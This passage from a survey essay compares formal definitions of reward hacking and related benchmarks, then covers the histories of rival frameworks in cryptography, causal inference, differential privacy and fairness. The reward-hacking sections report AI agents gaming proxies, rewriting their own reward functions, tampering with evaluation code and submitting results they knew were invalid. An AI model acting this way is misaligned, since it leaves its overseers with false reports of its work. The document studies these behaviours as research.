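J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition describes a pair of reward functions, whether or not any agent ever makes that change.

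Suppose a person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen. If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while its true score falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, and each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, no change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true score.

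Letting the robot choose at random makes the second proxy hackable too. Cleaning only the attic on a random half of days has a higher average proxy score than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 instead of 0), but a lower true score (0.5 instead of 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them values all policies the same. Over a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

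Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this too restrictive. They also wanted to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. If someone trains an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed, the result will be terrible, but they would call that a bad choice of reward and not reward hacking. Their definition uses a *reference policy* (in their words, a "base policy"), such as typical human driving. A talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes this policy as the behavior that a designer had in mind when writing the reward function, or the behavior in the data from which the function was learned. Reward hacking then requires two things:

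- The proxy and true rewards are positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- A policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from economics in which an employee neglects the parts of a job that nobody measures. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If people give a quality the weight w, the agent behaves as if its weight were

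- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, where r is its weight in the evaluation
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behavior that the evaluation drives. Wang and Huang proved that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, and that its work is worth less than it could have been.

For example, suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between formatting, which the evaluation measures, and accuracy, which it doesn't. Each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, w and r are both 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then behaves as if formatting had weight 1 and accuracy 0.5, so it splits its effort 80 to 20. The result is worth √80 + √20 ≈ 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split. The agent is hacking by this account, though it loses only about 5 percent of the possible value.

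Wang and Huang overstate their result when they call such distortion inevitable under any finite evaluation, because their model assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. An agent that maximized a single score would divide its effort perfectly if the score gave every quality the weight people give it, even though such a score reduces many numbers to one.

### Three policies, different verdicts

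Consider three policies, with returns measured as averages per step.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

Moving from B to C raises the proxy return by 4 and lowers the true return by 2, so the pair of reward functions is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose training on the proxy produces C. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, C can count as reward hacking if the reference policy is B, which is better than C, but not if it is A, which is worse. In Wang and Huang's account, C counts if it results from neglecting something the evaluation missed, because B shows that the agent could have done better.

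The returns alone don't determine whether the correlation condition holds. Suppose B spends half its time in each of two situations, where the true rewards are 4 and 6. If the proxy rewards are 3 and 7, the correlation is 1. If they are 7 and 3, both averages are still 5 but the correlation is −1, and moving from B to C no longer counts as reward hacking. If A earns exactly 0 at every step, its rewards don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

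The condition can also reject a harmless proxy. The delivery robot's two reward functions rank all its policies identically. On the direct route to the ward, the robot earns 0 and then 10 under the first function, and 4 and then −2 under the second. These rewards are negatively correlated, so the second function would not qualify as a proxy for the first, although an agent trained on it would behave perfectly. Potential-based shaping can therefore change what counts as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It can't change the result under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how policies rank.

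A one-way theorem still relates the two definitions. If the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy, and the two policies don't tie on the proxy, then they make the reward functions hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. The converse is false, as the example with A as the reference shows.

### How later papers restate the definitions

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues) credits Skalse and colleagues (2022) with defining reward hacking as the regime in which optimizing a proxy "strictly decreases" expected true performance. This turns the original claim, that some harmful change of policy exists, into a claim about what training does. An agent that goes from A to C in training gains 3 in true return, so it doesn't meet the survey's definition, but the original definition still counts its reward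 functions as hackable because of B. The survey's wording is closer to the informal description in the 2022 paper's abstract, where optimizing the proxy "leads to poor performance". But performance can be poor without being worse than it was at the start of training.

Laidlaw and colleagues also simplify the earlier result, reporting that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. This omits the exceptions for constant rewards and finite sets of policies. The attic and bedroom proxy is a counterexample when the robot can't choose at random.

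*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) restates Skalse and colleagues' definition accurately but omits the correlation condition from Laidlaw and colleagues' reference-policy definition. Without that condition, optimizing a reversed reward would count as reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the condition and builds a training method on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) draws on the same benchmark as Laidlaw and colleagues but describes reward hacking informally, as what happens when training on a proxy fails to produce the desired behavior.

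Marklund and colleagues' more serious objection is that neither definition shows whether an agent did harm. A policy can be worse than an excellent reference policy and still be useful. They propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Policy C is beneficial if that outcome would have been worth 2, and harmful if it would have been worth 4. To measure how harmful a policy is, they add a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. In the video game *Minecraft*, that world might be a random arrangement of blocks in place of a city that players had built.

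### Shared tasks in reinforcement learning

Researchers built shared test environments before they had formal definitions. In 2017, Jan Leike and co-authors released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds for testing unsafe behavior. In one, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but its proxy reward also pays out when it stands in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. In 2020, Ramana Kumar and co-authors released REALab, a platform for studying tampering by agents that are part of their environment. Skalse and colleagues, who cite REALab, call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle forbid any tampering that shows up in the state of the world.

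Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on the tomato task, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and three simulations from a 2022 benchmark by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty |
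|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out some political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | Puts the price of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Comes from a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing in the sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

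In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let the cars already on the highway go faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The penalty in the last column comes from a theorem about the definition. It grows with the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the states and actions that the trained policy visits differ from those that the reference policy visits. Let r now be the correlation. If the proxy return improves by d standard deviations, the true return improves by at least

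(1/r)(d − √((1 − r²)χ²))

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, d = 1 and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4 it is −0.25, so the true return might fall.

These experiments are better evidence for the method than for the choice of definition. On every task, the agent trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the reference policy, so its behavior would count as reward hacking under any of the three definitions. To tell the definitions apart, researchers would need milder cases, in which an agent exploits its proxy but still does better than the reference policy.

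The cleaning grid that Osei describes comes closer. One agent hid dirt under rugs. A second agent, which Osei penalized for hiding dirt, took two pieces to the bin and got the same sensor score. Because the proxy ranks the two agents equally, this pair does not meet Skalse and colleagues' strict test for a hackable proxy. Two hand-written policies barely meet it, since their average sensor scores differ by only 0.1. Over 20 random layouts, the policy that always hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor with a true score of 0, while the policy that always delivered dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 with a true score of 3.6.

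Hiding dirt under a rug is close to a textbook example of reward hacking, but on the same grid the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it if the correlation condition were applied literally, with the honest policy as the reference. Apart from shaping, the agent's training reward is the change in the sensor score, so an honest robot earns its proxy reward when it picks up dirt and its true reward later, when it drops the dirt in the bin. The two rewards never arrive at the same step, so their correlation under the honest policy is slightly negative and the condition fails.

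### Counting exploits in language models

All of these definitions are harder to apply to language models, because nobody can write down the true reward for a conversation. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. They did not train a chatbot on that model for comparison, because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

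Experimenters have mostly counted exploits rather than tested whether rival definitions of reward hacking pick out the same behavior. In 2024, Denison and co-authors trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so less than 1 percent of the time, though they had never trained on that behavior. Neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

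Two benchmarks instead test models as their developers supply them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks that require using software tools several times and leave room for shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks built from artificial data.

| Study | Models | What counts as hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and co-authors | Models trained on gameable tasks | Rewriting the reward function | Below 1% |
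| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 models from four developers | Shortcuts such as skipping checks, inferring answers from nearby data, or tampering with evaluation code | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| *BAITBENCH* | 7 agents | Exploiting a planted shortcut | 57.1% of runs |

The rates differ so much partly because the experiments offer different opportunities to cheat. Rewriting a reward function is a drastic step, while *BAITBENCH* has an inviting shortcut in every task. Its agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Changing the environment worked better in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where simple precautions cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 percent, without lowering task success. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often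 on harder versions.

An exploit rate does not show whether a model meets any of the formal definitions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two related models and reports a rate of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had further reinforcement learning. V3 is a natural reference policy. Suppose the true return is the number of tasks a model solves honestly, and the proxy return is that number plus its exploits. The honest totals below are invented, and the exploit counts follow from the two rates.

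| Out of 1,000 tasks | Solved honestly | Exploited | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 500 | 6 | 506 |
| R1-Zero, if more capable | 600 | 139 | 739 |
| R1-Zero, if less capable | 450 | 139 | 589 |

In the second row, R1-Zero cheats far more than V3 but is also better at the real task. It is not reward hacking relative to V3, and the two models are not a pair that would make the proxy hackable. In the third row, the exploit rate is the same, but the two models are such a pair, and R1-Zero is reward hacking relative to V3 if the correlation condition also holds.

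Some researchers have responded by making the rule for each task more exact. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into text games so that a program can detect whether a model uses them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking separately for each environment, because there is "often reasonable ambiguity" about whether a strategy qualifies. In one environment, hacking means expressing an intention to read code that reveals the correct answer. In another, citing the user's trust level as a reason counts as hacking, but citing whether a belief is true or false does not. Experiments with such specific rules are easier to repeat, but their results are harder to compare with those of other studies.

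### Whether the studies measure one phenomenon

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, as part of a review of 19 studies. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole concept, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

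Only two of the studies concerned reward hacking, the one by Denison and co-authors and a 2025 study by Bondarenko and co-authors. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the two address "related but distinct phenomena". Denison and co-authors showed that gaming can spread to reward tampering after an artificial course of training. Bondarenko and co-authors showed existing reasoning models gaming their task, under prompts that the reviewers found questionable. Neither study shows how readily the behavior would arise in ordinary use.

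Even so, the review counts the two as converging evidence, and rates the case for reward hacking as "weakly plausible" partly for that reason. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding, because two studies of different behaviors don't replicate each other, even if both are right. The review's literature search ended in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 benchmarks, which found exploits in models not specially trained to produce them. Those results partly address the reviewers' concern about artificial training, although the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* are still artificial.

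*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, advises against reporting a single combined rate for four mechanisms that are all called reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Wang and Huang's theorem is about the neglect of unmeasured qualities, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes clear examples of manipulating the environment.

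Researchers also disagree about where reward hacking ends. Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training, among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. Uuk and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because it can occur even when the reward is correct. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior and separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the limits of their environment, though it describes its categories as "somewhat overlapping".

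### Shared tasks without a shared definition

Common tasks have so far let each group keep its own definition of reward hacking. The tomato grid and the traffic simulation helped a method spread because researchers can try a new penalty on them without accepting the theory behind it. For the same reason, these tasks do little to test the theory. Each language-model benchmark has its own rule for what counts as reward hacking, and a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on another.

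To test the definitions themselves, researchers would need to apply all of them to the same runs. That would require recording not only exploits but also the proxy and true returns of several policies, including a reference policy chosen in advance and the best policy available. This is already possible in small grids. In Osei's grid, the published scores and a short calculation are enough to show that two definitions handle an obvious case of cheating poorly. Experiments on language models lack the true return, but a benchmark with planted exploits can approximate it by reporting how many tasks each model solved without cheating.

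## Histories from cryptography, causal inference, privacy and fairness

Most proofs that connect AI safety frameworks are only a few years old, too recent to judge their lasting effects. Four other fields have longer records, and each handled its rival frameworks differently. Cryptographers linked two models of encryption with a theorem, then built tools that mostly don't use it. Economists kept their own framework for causal questions, even though a rival can represent much of it. Privacy researchers replaced one definition with another, which soon had more than 200 variants. Fairness researchers proved that several popular criteria conflict but kept using all of them.

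### Cryptography: two models of an encrypted message

The *symbolic* model, which grew out of work by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, treats an encrypted message as a formal expression. {M}K stands for the message M encrypted with the key K. An attacker who has {M}K can obtain M if they also have K, and otherwise learns nothing about M. These rules are simple enough for a program to search for attacks.

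In the *computational* model, keys and messages are strings of bits, and encryption is an algorithm that makes random choices. The attacker can be any program that runs in reasonable time. Such a program might guess a few bits of a key, so security means its chance of success is negligible. Proofs in this model are closer to real systems, but they are long and easy to get wrong.

In *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (2000), Abadi and Rogaway observed that the symbolic and computational models came from "two mostly separate communities". Abadi came from the symbolic side, where he had helped create an early logic for analyzing security protocols, and Rogaway came from the computational side, where he had worked on definitions of secure encryption. They wrote that a typical computational researcher would call the symbolic approach naive, and that symbolic researchers themselves warned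 that their proofs did not guarantee security.

Their theorem starts from what an attacker can see. A box, □, replaces every part of a message that the attacker cannot decrypt. Two messages are symbolically equivalent if they then look the same, apart from the names of the keys.

| First message | Second message | What the attacker sees | Symbolically equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0}K | {1}K | □ in both cases | Yes |
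| K together with {0}K | K together with {1}K | 0 in one case, 1 in the other | No |
| {0}K | {K}K | □ in both cases | Yes, but the theorem does not apply |

In the computational model, each message corresponds to a probability distribution over bit strings, because keys and encryption are random. Two distributions are *indistinguishable* if every efficient program outputs "1" with almost the same probability on both. The difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/η, 1/η², 1/η³ and so on as the security parameter η, such as the key length, grows.

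Abadi and Rogaway proved that symbolic equivalence implies indistinguishability under two conditions. Neither message may contain a *key cycle*, such as a key encrypted with itself, and the encryption must hide whether two encrypted messages have the same content, whether they used the same key, and how long they are. For the first pair in the table, an analyst only has to notice that both messages reduce to a box. The theorem then implies that no efficient program can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with more than a negligible advantage.

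The last row shows why key cycles matter. An encryption scheme could work normally except when the message is the key itself, in which case it reveals the key. An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot trigger this flaw, so the scheme can pass the usual tests of security. But if someone sends {K}K, the key encrypted under itself, the attacker learns the key and can read everything encrypted with it. Symbolic researchers generally allowed key cycles without comment, while Abadi and Rogaway considered some restriction on them essential within the prevailing computational approach.

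The converse of this theorem fails for what Abadi and Rogaway called "fairly trivial reasons". For example, a scheme that can encrypt only certain strings may replace both 0 and 1 with the same default string. Nobody can then distinguish the messages in the second row, although they are not symbolically equivalent.

The comparison also exposed an assumption that neither side had examined closely, that encryption hides which key was used. Standard computational definitions did not require this, although common methods did it anyway. Abadi and Rogaway needed the property to match the symbolic model, and Mihir Bellare and co-authors were studying it independently at the same time. The reward tampering diagrams similarly exposed assumptions.

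### How cryptographers got around the conditions

Researchers first tried to weaken the theorem's conditions. In *Computational and Information-Theoretic Soundness and Completeness of Formal Encryption*, Adão, Bana and Scedrov (2005) extended the theorem to encryption that reveals which key it used, or both that and the message's length. This brought the theory closer to ordinary encryption, which usually reveals length. They also proved completeness theorems, which give a converse.

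Others proved similar theorems, known as *computational soundness* results, for further kinds of cryptography. In slides from a 2015 talk, *Computer-aided cryptography*, Barthe summed up this work as a "great success, but some limitations". *Computationally Complete Symbolic Attacker in Action* (2012) notes that earlier theorems required every string of bits to have a single possible reading as a symbolic message. XOR, a basic operation that combines two strings bit by bit, was also hard to handle.

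*Towards Unconditional Soundness* (Bana and Comon-Lundh, 2012) lists what an attacker cannot do and allows everything else. Conventional symbolic models list what an attacker can do and treat everything else as impossible, so a theorem about them needs extra conditions to rule out the unlisted things that real attackers can do. In Bana and Comon-Lundh's model, each item on the list follows from an assumption about the encryption in use, so a symbolic proof automatically holds in the computational model. Their approach therefore does not need to exclude XOR or key cycles in advance.

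At first, researchers had to write these proofs by hand, separately for each possible run of a protocol up to some limit. Baelde, Delaune and colleagues removed much of that work with Squirrel, a program they presented in *An Interactive Prover for Protocol Verification in the Computational Model*. One of their examples is a wireless tag that identifies itself to a reader. The tag sends a fresh random number with a code computed from that number and a secret key. The reader accepts if the code matches a key in its database.

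A Squirrel user can prove that nobody can impersonate the tag by entering four commands. The main step applies the assumption that nobody can forge a code without the key. If the reader accepts a code, someone with the key must have computed it earlier. Only the tag does so, and only for numbers it has just chosen, so the accepted message must have come from the tag. The user never handles a probability, yet the conclusion holds against any efficient attacker. However, unlike some other tools, Squirrel gives no numerical bound on the attacker's chance of success.

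Baelde and colleagues say they took this approach because soundness theorems "only apply under strong hypotheses" and are hard to combine. *A Logic and an Interactive Prover for the Computational Post-Quantum Security* (2022) later extended the approach and presented the first machine-checked protocol proofs that hold against attackers with quantum computers.

### Whether the tools use the theorem

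*SoK: Computer-Aided Cryptography*, a survey by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, suggests that most tools do not depend on soundness theorems. Of the 21 symbolic tools and 9 computational tools it compares, only F7 is in both groups. Its review of protocol design mentions soundness theorems only as further reading.

The survey's case studies support the same conclusion. One study of TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and one of the Signal messaging protocol each used both ProVerif, a symbolic tool, and CryptoVerif, a computational one. If a soundness theorem had covered these protocols, the symbolic proof would have implied the basic computational guarantee, although CryptoVerif also calculates numerical bounds.

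The theorem still seems to have mattered as a statement of what a good tool should achieve. Squirrel's proofs look symbolic but hold in the computational model, the combination Abadi and Rogaway wanted. The two communities also had more contact, partly through tools and shared tasks. Bruno Blanchet created both ProVerif and CryptoVerif, and the effort to standardize TLS 1.3 drew in people from both communities. Even so, Barbosa and colleagues described the two kinds of design-level security as the work of "two largely separate communities", almost the same phrase that Abadi and Rogaway had used.

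### Causal inference: when one framework represents another

Researchers who study cause and effect also have two main frameworks. In the *potential outcomes* framework, which Donald Rubin developed from Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments, each person has one outcome for every possible treatment. If Ann's headache would last one hour with aspirin and three without it, aspirin shortens it by two hours, though nobody can observe both outcomes.

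The *structural* framework, developed mainly by Judea Pearl, starts from functions that compute each variable from its causes. To find the effect of aspirin, a researcher removes the function that determines whether Ann takes it, sets that variable to a fixed value, and recomputes the variables it affects. The functions can also be drawn as a graph. Causal influence diagrams in AI safety come from this tradition.

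Pearl has claimed that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other", while critics have replied that the comparison takes the structural framework's assumptions for granted. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, worked out exactly when a structural model can represent a potential outcomes model, in the sense of giving the same probabilities for all the outcomes it defines. This is possible if and only if someone can fill in the model's missing potential outcomes so that two rules hold:

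- *Composition*: forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- *Reversibility*: if forcing Z to equal z makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to equal y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y when neither is forced.

Careless choices of variables can break composition, even though it may sound impossible to break. Suppose Ben takes 300 milligrams of aspirin and feels well, but would feel sick after 600. A researcher records only whether Ben took aspirin, and uses the larger dose to work out what would happen if someone gave him aspirin. In the resulting model, Ben takes aspirin and feels well, yet giving him aspirin would make him sick.

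Ibeling and Icard proved that any potential outcomes model that breaks the rules is a simplified version of a more detailed model that a structural model can represent. This supports part of what each side claimed. Potential outcomes are the more general formalism, but the extra generality covers only models that leave out relevant detail.

### A shared result with a hidden assumption

Their most practical example concerns the *local average treatment effect*, a well-known result by Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist. Suppose that a trial assigns people to a drug at random but some ignore the assignment. Being assigned to the drug raises the share of people who take it by 50 percentage points and the share who recover by 10. The result then relies on two stated assumptions:

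- *Monotonicity*: nobody does the opposite of what the trial assigns them to do.
- *Exclusion*: the assignment affects recovery only through the drug.

Half the people are therefore *compliers*, who take the drug only if assigned to it, and they account for the whole change in recovery. The drug must raise their recovery rate by 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Ibeling and Icard showed that, besides these assumptions, the calculation requires the effect of taking the drug to be the same whether or not the model specifies the person's assignment. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had introduced this condition as a matter of notation. It follows from composition and exclusion in a structural model, but it can fail in a general potential outcomes model. Ibeling and Icard constructed a family of potential outcomes models in which the calculation always gives 0.5, while the true effect can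 be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

The best-known result of one framework therefore relies implicitly on a principle from the other. The dependence also runs the other way, because a causal graph can show that the assignment affects whether people take the drug, but not that the assignment never makes anyone do the opposite of what they were assigned. That assumption, called monotonicity, has to be added separately.

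### Why economists kept potential outcomes

Ibeling and Icard deliberately left aside which framework is more useful in practice. Imbens (2019, revised 2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, addresses that question for economics. He gives five features of potential outcomes that may explain their popularity:

- They make it easy to state assumptions such as monotonicity. Economists often study incentives, and expect that paying people to do something will not make them less likely to do it.
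- They fit existing economic models, including supply and demand.
- Popular methods in economics use few variables, and researchers worked out long ago what each method can measure. A graph helps most when there are many variables.
- They allow for differences in how people respond to the same treatment.
- Their developers also gave practical advice on designing studies and estimating effects from limited data.

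Supply and demand is the clearest example of a problem that causal graphs fit poorly. Suppose buyers want 10 − p units at price p and sellers offer p units. The market settles at a price of 5, and 5 units are sold. The data show only that point, but the demand function also gives the quantity buyers would want at every other price, so it is a set of potential outcomes. Price and quantity determine each other, whereas the usual causal graphs have no loops. Imbens tried drawing the market in two ways and was satisfied with neither. In the version he found more accurate, some nodes are whole functions instead of variables, and he doubted that the standard rules for graphs would help.

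In 1998 Pearl invited Imbens to present an analysis of supply and demand to his research group at the University of California, Los Angeles. Imbens recalls that the talk failed to convey how economists think about the subject. Their direct contact did not produce a common framework.

Another reason Imbens gives, which has little to do with mathematics, is that books on causal graphs had few detailed examples using real data. He contrasts this with three methods that economists adopted quickly once convincing applications appeared. One of them, regression discontinuity, compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the passing mark on an exam. Psychologists introduced it in 1960, but economists hardly used it until several examples caught their attention in the early 2000s. It is now standard in economics courses.

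Imbens helped his field make the choice he describes, and he acknowledges that he works mainly with potential outcomes. His account is therefore good evidence of how a leading user of that framework saw the alternatives, but weaker evidence of why other economists chose as they did. He still recommends Pearl's books to nearly everyone doing empirical social science, and thinks graphs should have had more influence on economics.

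None of his five reasons requires the frameworks to be mathematically different. Even a completely general representation theorem might give an economist no new estimate, no dataset and no easier way to write down monotonicity. Direct preference optimization, by contrast, spread quickly after a proof that let developers skip a stage of training.

### Privacy: from properties of data to properties of a process

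In the early 2000s, the leading formal definition of anonymous data was *k-anonymity*, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney developed. It requires every combination of identifying details, such as age range and postcode, to appear in at least k records. This doesn't always protect people. If three men in their forties share a postcode and all three have diabetes, their records are 3-anonymous, but anyone who knows that a neighbor is among them learns that he has diabetes.

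Researchers repaired the definition several times. One repair, *l-diversity*, requires variety in the sensitive information within each group. In *SoK: Differential Privacies*, Desfontaines and Pejó (2019, revised 2022) write that these definitions share a flaw because they treat anonymity as a property of a dataset. Two identical tables can reveal different things if their publishers produced them by different methods.

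*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2006, applies to the process that produces an output. Let M be a randomized process, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) is in S].

A small ε means that one person's data can hardly affect the output. In one survey design, each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Each answer is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, but together the answers can be used to estimate q, the true share of yeses. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so if 40 percent answer "yes", the estimate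 of q is 30 percent.

Differential privacy came partly from cryptography. Desfontaines and Pejó trace its central condition to the notion of indistinguishability that Abadi and Rogaway used. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* attributes much of differential privacy's success to the fact that researchers no longer have to guess what an attacker knows and can calculate the combined privacy loss from several data releases. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau all adopted it.

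### More than 200 variants

Despite its success, the field still has many definitions of differential privacy. Danger (2022), in *Differential Privacy*, reports more than 200 variants and extensions, and Desfontaines and Pejó counted about 225. Their figure includes every definition presented as new, so it overstates the number of distinct ideas. Researchers had invented some definitions several times under different names and had given the same name to different definitions. Many introduced a variant without comparing it with related ones.

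Desfontaines and Pejó sort the variants by which part of the original guarantee they change. A variant may measure privacy loss differently, protect something other than one person's record, protect some people more than others, or assume that the attacker has limited knowledge or computing power. Changes of different types can be combined, which helps explain why there are so many variants.

The most common variant adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the formula. In this (ε, δ)-version, the original guarantee is the special case δ = 0. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give an exact translation into the language of statistical tests. Suppose an attacker looks at the output and guesses whether Ann's record was in the data. Let FP be the chance of wrongly guessing that it was, and FN the chance of wrongly guessing that it wasn't.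 Then (ε, δ)-privacy is equivalent to the two conditions

FP + e^ε × FN ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε × FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ.

With e^ε = 3 and δ = 0, an attacker who keeps the false positive rate at 5 percent will have a false negative rate of at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85 percent. The two versions are equivalent, but the second is easier to explain to someone deciding whether to share their data.

### Why convertible variants persist

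Other translations lose information, which gives researchers a reason to keep both variants. The original definition limits the worst possible privacy loss, which may be rare. Suppose someone answers the survey question twice, choosing at random each time whether to lie. The evidence about their true answer is strongest when both replies are truthful, which happens 9 times in 16 and gives a privacy loss of 2ε. The replies cancel out 6 times in 16, and both point the wrong way once in 16. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses the same distribution to argue for tracking the whole range of losses instead of only the maximum.

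*Zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016, limits this range with a single number, ρ. When someone runs several queries on the same data, their values of ρ add up. A process with a given ρ also satisfies (ε, δ)-privacy for any δ above 0, with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The order of adding and converting makes a large difference. Suppose an analyst runs 100 queries, each with ρ = 0.0005, and wants a total δ of 10⁻⁵. The first method in the table converts each query separately and then adds the values of ε and δ, a basic rule that *Solo* (Abuah, Darais and Near, 2021) calls sequential composition.

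| Method | Cost of each query | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert each query, then add | ε = 0.18, δ = 10⁻⁷ | 18 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Add the values of ρ, then convert once | ρ = 0.0005 | 1.57 | 10⁻⁵ |

Both rows use the same queries and noise. The guarantee in the first row allows one person's data to make an output about 65 million times as likely, which is no practical protection, while the factor in the second is about 5. There are better rules for adding up (ε, δ) privacy losses, but Abuah and colleagues note that zero-concentrated privacy and the related Rényi variant give even tighter totals.

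The conversion also works in only one direction. *Duet* (2019) explains that (ε, δ)-privacy permits a catastrophic failure with probability δ. A process that published each person's full record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the definition, and in a database of a million people it would expose about ten of them. Such a process would not satisfy zero-concentrated privacy for any finite ρ.

These variants survive because researchers can convert between them, doing the calculations in one and reporting the result in another that readers already know. The more useful translations in privacy connect definitions that stay different, whereas Opal looks for preference-training methods that are the same.

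Not every variant has such a clear use. Desfontaines and Pejó hoped their classification would help people find an existing definition before inventing another, but their count through 2021 showed no sign of a slowdown. Their evidence of duplicate inventions suggests that some of the growth came from researchers not knowing about one another's work.

### Fairness: criteria that cannot all hold

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that made the program replied that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two sides defined fairness differently.

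For one group of people, define four quantities:

- p, the *base rate*, is the share who reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labels high risk, out of all those who do not reoffend.

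Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these always satisfy

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

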